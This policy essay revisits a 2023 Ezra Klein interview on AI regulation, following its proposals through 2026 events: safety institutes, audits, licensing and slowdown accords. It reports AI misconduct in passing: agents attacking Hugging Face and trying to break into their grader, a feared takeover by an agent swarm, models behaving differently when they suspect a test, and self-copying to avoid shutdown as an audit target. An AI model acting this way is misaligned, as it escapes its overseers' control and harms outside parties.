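Wiblin suggested that people neglect business models because they don't know what policy could do about them. Klein conceded that he had no plausible policy ready either. If he were king, he said, he would forbid companies to make money from AI that manipulates consumers. He was thinking of companions such as Replika and Inflection's Pi, which he found impressive and very pleasant to talk to. A system like that could get to know someone over years and then use that knowledge to influence them.

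Manipulation would be hard to define, since most advertising tries to change what people do. The European Union's AI Act bans manipulative techniques only where they distort someone's behaviour and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Klein's version is much broader, and a court would need to distinguish a manipulative AI companion from a persuasive salesman.

His other proposal was to make beneficial uses of AI more profitable. The government could publish a list of drugs or scientific problems and offer a billion dollars to whoever built an AI that solved one. He compared this to the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, which subsidised clean energy so heavily that more companies wanted to build it. As far as he knew, nobody had paid DeepMind for AlphaFold. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper later shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it, but roughly half a million dollars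 awarded afterwards will not change what investors fund.

Prizes work best when judges can check the answer. Protein folding had a long-running contest in which teams predicted structures that laboratories had measured but not yet published, and few problems have such a clear test. Klein also expected believers in AGI to object that a general system will soon outdo all the narrow ones and make the effort look silly. He discounted this objection because he doubted that AGI was near. The objection is stronger now. In November 2026, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that AI was surpassing human abilities "in domain after domain", and most of the systems doing so are general.

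Klein also accused effective altruism of having a blind spot about capitalism. Wiblin replied that many in the movement already feared the race between companies. That was true, but it answered only half of the accusation, because someone can worry about how fast companies are racing without asking why they all race to build the same product. The movement's largest donor, Dustin Moskovitz, made his fortune at Facebook, which may have made advertising an awkward subject, though Klein offered no evidence beyond his impression.

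OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026 for Americans on its free and cheapest plans, though Sam Altman had called advertising a last resort in 2024. The company promised to keep ads separate from answers and not to let them influence what the chatbot writes. Meta had gone further in December 2025, when it began using people's conversations with its AI assistant to choose their ads. Neither company announced anything like the patient manipulation that Klein described. But OpenAI can change its policy of separating ads from answers if it needs the money.

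AI companies turned out to make more money by selling to businesses, above all for writing software. This supports Klein's general point in a way he did not foresee, because the skill customers paid for also speeds up AI research. According to Amodei, AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems now help to build their successors. A ban on manipulating consumers would not have affected that skill.

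Klein developed the positive half of his argument in a New York Times column of 31 May 2026, "We Have to Take the Future of A.I. Into Our Own Hands". The blog post New Savanna's *A Public Agenda for AI [Ezra Klein]* (2026) includes Claude's summary of the column. Klein complained that the debate was almost entirely about preventing harm and hardly ever about what the public wanted from AI. Besides a publicly controlled model, he proposed cheap computing power for universities and public agencies, new public datasets, and help for citizens dealing with government services. He replaced his earlier idea of billion-dollar prizes with guaranteed markets, in which the government promises in advance to buy a solution, as it did with Covid vaccines under Operation Warp Speed. He also noted that AlphaFold's success had depended on the Protein Data Bank, which public money has supported since the 1970s.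 A prize alone would therefore probably not have produced AlphaFold.

### The call to slow down in 2026

In September 2026 some of the most powerful people in the industry called for a slowdown, a plea that Klein had expected to fail. A swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, although nobody had asked them to and the attack was unrelated to their task. The agents had also tried to break into the grader scoring their performance. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet, and he concluded that companies had to improve their models more slowly.

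His plan had three parts. Each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably, according to Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*

The government responded within two days. Saunders (2026) reports in *AIPolitics 29* that Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, opposed a moratorium on two Sunday programmes and said that safety was the companies' responsibility. David Sacks told Amodei to go ahead and stop pretending to need permission. President Trump said that whoever wins AI wins. On 29 September he brought OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia to the White House, where they signed a one-page accord that he called "morally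 binding". Basu reports that the accord calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight, and refers only vaguely to future laws. Amodei signed it and called it "a start".

These events fit Klein's rule fairly well. Amodei had insisted that pacing did not mean halting, and much of what he wanted was the kind of standard Klein recommended, with time to make a model safe and an outsider to confirm that it was. The signatories accepted outside checks, at least on paper, while the White House rejected the slowdown. Spencer Cox, the Republican governor of Utah, made the same distinction, ruling out a moratorium but saying that the federal government needed a much bigger role. But Johnson did not want Congress to impose standards either. Because the accord is voluntary, the events of September show that it is easier to get a standard signed than a slowdown, but not whether Congress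 would make a standard compulsory.

The public was more willing than its leaders to slow AI down. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that in five national polls in 2026, between 55 and 77 percent of American adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. Each poll worded the question differently, and people who agree that AI is moving too fast may not vote for a candidate who would stop it. Still, Klein had called "we're going to slow you down" a weak political position, and these majorities make it look stronger than he thought. Congress could agree on a more concrete demand that month. A House committee had voted 52 to 0 for a bill about making data centres pay for the power infrastructure they need, although Saunders points out that it only obliges state regulators to consider the idea.

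Klein's forecast about Altman was less accurate. He thought Altman would not keep his job for long after saying that OpenAI had gone too far. Altman endorsed the call for a slower pace, put off OpenAI's stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", and was still running the company at the end of the month. But he had not given up much. On the day of the accord, OpenAI announced a range of more independent AI products, and it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from investors.

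Some critics on the left wanted regulation but distrusted the people asking for it. Karpf agreed with Amodei about the commercial race but pointed out that Anthropic was winning it, and objected to letting the industry regulate itself. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, also wanted rules that Anthropic and OpenAI had not designed. Wimbish and Dayen suspected that the companies' heavy spending explained their sudden interest in slowing down, and called an agreement among them a cartel. Amodei could be right whatever his motives, but the worry about a cartel is a good argument for Klein's approach, because if the government sets the standard, the companies don't need to agree among themselves how fast to go.

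Klein has interviewed people at both ends of this argument. In October 2025 his guest was Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks superhuman AI would kill everyone and wants an international agreement to stop its development. A year later, in The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn’t Power* (2026), he talked to Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who argues that AI is similar enough to earlier technologies for society to handle it in familiar ways. The episode's description treats "What kind of technology is this?" as the central question in the debate, much as Klein did in 2023. According to the summary, Klein's own agenda of May 2026 includes no measure to slow AI down.

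On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that more than 100 technical staff would move from advancing the models to work such as alignment. No particular incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial". The delay shows that a leading company can pause voluntarily. But Anthropic chose the length of the delay itself, whereas Klein wanted a test that a company could fail.

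In the same essay Amodei called a full pause "infeasible and undesirable" and asked Congress for a law with five elements. Three of them, risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, fit Klein's rule. The other two are limits on speed, one of them meant to prevent AI from taking over its own improvement entirely. Amodei added them to address a problem that Klein's rule does not cover. A company could keep using a model it never releases to build the next one, and a standard for releasing products would not prevent that. Congress would have to regulate what developers do internally, which Amodei is asking for under the name "speed limits", the sort of label Klein expected to lose.

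## Which public institutions to build

Standards for companies are useful only if the government has people who can tell when a company fails them. Klein thought Washington had far too few such people. He was more confident that the country needed them than he was about any particular rule they might enforce, and he told 80,000 Hours that strong national institutions were "very high on my list".

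### Three hundred experts

Klein pictured a government institution, probably a separate one, with 300 excellent AI experts from different fields on salaries high enough to compete with AI companies. They could advise, regulate and audit, and perhaps build AI for purposes that the public cares about but no company can profit from. He didn't mind much if the first remit was slightly wrong, because an existing institution can change its priorities in a crisis without having to find staff first.

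A few months after the interview, the federal government set up something like this, the US AI Safety Institute. It was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that works on measurement and technical standards, and it had no power to stop the release of a model. According to EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute* (2025), the institute began with $10 million, and in August 2024 it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to test their models.

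The US AI Safety Institute has since been renamed twice. In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and complained that national security had been used as cover for "censorship and regulations" for too long. FedScoop judged that its main role stayed more or less the same. *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (The News International, 2026) reports that President Trump ordered federal agencies in September 2026 to call AI "super intelligence". The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

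The turnover of the centre's directors has probably done more damage than its renaming. A new director appointed in April 2026 left within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the head of NIST took over as acting director (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). In November the centre still had no permanent leader, and two former officials said that its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office (ABC News, 2026, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*). Critics fear that the White House will soften findings that embarrass the industry, while others hope that being closer to the president will bring the centre more money.

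The centre needs more money. Congress gave NIST $55 million for AI research in the 2026 budget and set aside $10 million of that for the centre, according to a letter from House members that Brad Carson's group ARI (2026) published. The centre's first budget was also $10 million. Split among 300 experts, that would be about $33,000 each, with nothing left for computers. IFP, a Washington think tank, puts the operating budget at $15 million and calls even that too small for the centre's tasks. Britain's equivalent gets about eight times as much as Congress set aside.

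Few people in Washington defend the current figure. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, thinks the centre needs close to $100 million a year, which could pay for Klein's 300 (FedScoop, *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Obernolte in January 2026 that the centre "can certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026). In June the House Science Committee advanced Obernolte's bill to put the centre into law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). The centre had no protection in statute, which is partly why a secretary of commerce could so easily rename or shrink it.

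Wiblin said that the British government was taking extinction risk more seriously than Washington was. Klein suspected that Britain was freer to worry because it did not expect to dominate the technology, and he thought that what happened in the US and China would matter more. But the British taskforce Wiblin had in mind grew into the UK AI Security Institute, which is the closest thing to the body Klein described. American companies let it test their models before release, even though it is outside the US.

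### A Manhattan Project by another name

Klein was "very much for" spending billions of public dollars on making AI safe. Wiblin had described the idea as a Manhattan Project for AI safety and said that Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, had spoken in favour of it. Klein objected only to the name, which he thought would lose votes because people did not believe they needed such a project. He would ask instead for a strong public research programme on AI in general, with a good share of it for safety and interpretability.

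Klein's second reason to start with general research was that if the country already had a Manhattan Project for AI, it could expand the safety part when people became frightened. The cost is small for a national budget, though large for most companies. He expected good engineers to be harder to get than money. Wiblin guessed that researchers were doing about 100 times as much work on making AI more capable as on controlling it, and hoped for a ratio of ten to one. Klein agreed with that goal.

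Wiblin asked what would stop researchers from spending the safety money on capabilities research, which is more fun and profitable. Klein thought this was an easy problem because Congress writes the purpose of the money into the appropriation, the law that grants it, as it does for energy research and medical research at the National Institutes of Health. He thought it was harder to get the people who draft the law to listen to advocates.

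This is too optimistic in one respect. Teaching a model to follow instructions reliably makes it both safer and a better product, so a programme manager can honestly describe much commercial work as safety research. Congress can name the purpose, but the agency still needs experts who can tell which projects serve it.

The people drafting the budget may also have other aims. NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026) sets out a plan to raise the centre's funding from $11 million to $28 million in 2027. The plan's stated aims are faster innovation, worldwide adoption of American AI, and "technological and marketplace dominance over foreign competitors". Klein's mechanism worked as he said it would, but for people whose priorities differ from his.

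Publicly funded AI safety research has stayed small. The UK institute announced a £15 million fund for alignment research in July 2025, with help from other governments and companies. The leading American technology companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres and other infrastructure (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Public funding at this scale cannot change Wiblin's ratio much.

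### Audits and what they certify

Wiblin described an audit as a deliberate attempt to make a model misbehave. Before release, an outside tester would try to get the model to copy itself to new servers to avoid being turned off, help make a biological weapon, or commit crimes on request. If the tester succeeded, the company would have to fix the model and try again.

Klein liked audits in theory, but he wanted to know how good the auditors were and whether they could keep up with new releases. He responded to the idea that an audited model must be fine by asking, "How would we know that?" He worried about audit-washing because a weak audit could be worse than none. After a bad audit, the company can say that its model passed, and legislators may stop asking questions, whereas without one everyone knows that nobody has checked the model.

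He also pointed out that an audit describes a model on the day of the test. Most systems in 2023 did not learn from each conversation, so customers used more or less the same model that the auditor had tested. A system that keeps learning after its release may pick up abilities or habits that it did not have during the test. A regulator would then need to test it repeatedly or limit how much it could change between tests. Wiblin said this sounded completely alarming, and Klein agreed.

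Neither of them discussed what happens if a model can tell that it is being tested. Models sometimes say they suspect a test, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved worse in some cases when Anthropic's researchers suppressed its internal signs of recognising one. Good behaviour in a test is therefore weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

The US government set up its own pre-release review in 2026, but companies do not have to take part. Trump signed the order that created it, Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June. David Sacks, by then outside the White House, got the testing period cut to 30 days and kept the scheme voluntary when others wanted it compulsory, according to a source quoted in Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). The order also states that it does not authorise any "mandatory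 governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

By early August, the administration had settled the details of the tests, which measure how well a model can hack. Days earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) noted that a White House official did not say what the government would measure or how it would report the results. The framework was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

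Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed report on how a model breaks into networks could help criminals. But the public cannot judge what passing a test means without knowing what the test covers. The Federation of American Scientists made a similar complaint in October in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), arguing that people should not have to accept what AI produces on "institutional faith" alone.

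The centre has also been publishing less. In June Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to the White House about reports that someone had told the centre to stop publishing its test results on frontier models (Sen. Budd's office, 2026). It still publishes some work. NIST lists new draft guidance from the centre, including a document on measuring how much AI helps people carry out a task, and the centre assessed the Chinese model GLM-5.2 over the summer. It seems to have gone quiet mainly about American models, which American legislators could do most about.

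Under the White House accord of September, each company is also to hire an "independent external auditor" to assess whether its internal controls are working, and a committee of its board will read the reports. This is closer to a financial audit than to the tests Wiblin described. An auditor could correctly find that a company had followed all its own procedures without learning whether its model would help someone make a weapon. Trump said he would name somebody to oversee the accord, but by November his administration had not said how it would check that the companies were complying.

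In October, Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, urged the administration to mandate federal safety standards and independent testing (Johnson, 2026, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*). They also wanted agencies to test whether models can escape from the closed environments where developers run them.

### Licences for the largest models

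Under a licensing system, a company would have to show that it could train a very large model responsibly before it was allowed to start. Wiblin added that the government could let only licensed projects use the most powerful AI supercomputers, which would make the rule easier to enforce.

Klein could see the case for licensing if AI is a weapon, since nobody would want a secret weapon developed outside a secure, trusted facility. But if AI is the most important consumer technology of its time, licensing seems likely to favour Google, Meta and Microsoft, which have the lawyers and lobbyists to get through any application. He expected members of Congress to get "real antsy" about creating almost a government-protected monopoly. Some people in the industry also thought that small developers could catch up if the law let them, and Meta was talking about giving more of its work away.

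In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a framework for a law requiring companies that build sophisticated general-purpose models such as GPT-4 to get a license from an independent body. Sam Altman had asked their subcommittee for a licensing agency that May. The framework never became law.

Two years later the same senators tried again with a bill that would make the Energy Department run mandatory reviews of advanced AI systems. Hawley welcomed Trump's June 2026 order but said "I would go farther" and pass the bill, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). The order, by contrast, includes a clause against licensing.

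Klein predicted both the result and one of the arguments. In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of frightening people to get regulations that would suit it, a harsher form of the monopoly objection. The objection is fair, but it applies less to a licence that only a handful of companies would need. If only training runs costing hundreds of millions of dollars required a licence, start-ups without that much money would not need one.

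Foreign developers are a bigger problem for licensing. The Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of its model GLM-5.2, which are the numbers needed to run a copy. An American licensing requirement would not have stopped Z.ai from publishing them, and Americans could still have downloaded them. Licensing can delay the most dangerous models only while unlicensed models remain well behind.

### An atomic energy agency for AI

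An international body could in principle deal with foreign developers. Altman and the UN secretary-general had both suggested a version of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities to check that countries use them only for peaceful purposes. In return, the nuclear powers share civilian technology such as reactors and medical applications. Many leaders of AI companies had told Klein privately that they wished an international public body would take over their work as AGI came closer. Klein did not think this would happen, because he knew of no precedent for internationalising a consumer technology.

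Klein doubted the comparison with nuclear inspections. Uranium is hard to obtain and enrich, which gives inspectors something to look for, and even so the system did not stop Israel, Pakistan or North Korea from getting the bomb. AI had also had no equivalent of Hiroshima to show everyone what it could do. Inspections also need to be backed by a threat. If Brazil wanted its own advanced AI and gave it some role in national defence, he asked, "are we going to bomb Brazil?" The more a country's economy came to depend on AI, the more its government would want a system it controlled.

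The first doubt is weaker than he made it sound. Advanced AI chips are scarce too, since a few companies make nearly all of them with machines that are very hard to copy, and a large data centre is difficult to hide. Inspectors could count chips and check how owners use them. But chips have far more innocent uses than uranium. Better methods also keep reducing the number of chips a developer needs for a given result, so a limit set this year may be too loose next year.

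An agreement between the United States and China would also avoid much of the Brazil problem. At first, the two governments would need to verify only each other's largest projects, and each would have a reason to comply as long as the other did. Amodei's September 2026 plan includes trying to reach an agreement with authoritarian states. A US-China deal could provide more time while the two countries were well ahead of everyone else, though it would not bind a third country forever.

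Both governments would have to want a slower race, and Klein worried that they might not. Wiblin hoped that the national security establishment would step in once AI was plainly dangerous, since it already knows how to keep biological weapons away from people inside the country. Klein replied that "national security tends to think in terms of dominance over others" rather than risk to the whole population. After Hiroshima, governments negotiated treaties, but several also concluded that they needed many nuclear bombs.

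Washington's recent choices fit that warning. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Trump created a Super Intelligence Force that includes Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge. Its purpose is to ensure that America "continues to lead the World", according to *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (ABC News, 2026). Even the testing centre's duties include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments and ensuring American dominance of international standards, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. An agency with those duties can still test models well, but an arms-control agreement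 is unlikely to begin there.

### How much time there is

All of these institutions take years to build, and Klein thought they could work only if AI improved slowly enough. He told Wiblin that "policy is a lagging field" and does not stay ahead of exponential progress. If there was no very fast takeoff, he thought audits made a great deal of sense and institutions could develop alongside the technology.

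In July 2023 Klein leaned towards the slower case. He was waiting to see whether GPT-5 and Google's Gemini would be a big jump in language models, and he was not convinced they would be. By March 2025 he had changed his mind about AGI. He said in his introduction to an interview with Ben Buchanan, President Biden's former special adviser on AI, that people in the companies and in government kept telling him AGI would arrive within two or three years, and that he thought they were right. He also complained that the country was unprepared, partly because nobody could say what preparing would involve. The 300 experts he had proposed would have been a start on that preparation.

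His October 2026 guest, Arvind Narayanan, gave a reason to think regulators have more time to act, even if AI progresses very quickly in the laboratory. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), he and Sayash Kapoor argued that a new ability changes the world only after people build products around it and organisations reorganise their work to use them, which can take decades. The argument is strongest for hospitals and courts, where people decide how quickly to adopt a tool. It is weaker for a system that can break into computers by itself, because it can harm people who have not adopted it.

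Progress in the laboratory has meanwhile been fast. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), a paper from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that the length of tasks AI systems can finish, measured by how long they take a skilled person, had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Most of the tasks involve software, so the trend may not hold for other kinds of work. But Klein said that policy does not stay ahead of curves of this kind, and according to Amodei, progress became much faster still in the summer of 2026. Both the METR trend and Amodei's account suggest that progress is faster than the modest pace on which Klein based his advice.

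Government can also move fast. The Trump administration went from an executive order to a finished set of hacking tests in about two months. It did this by keeping the tests voluntary and narrow and giving the work to agencies that already had the staff. Compulsory testing needs Congress, and the bill from Hawley and Blumenthal had already waited there for nine months when Trump signed his order.
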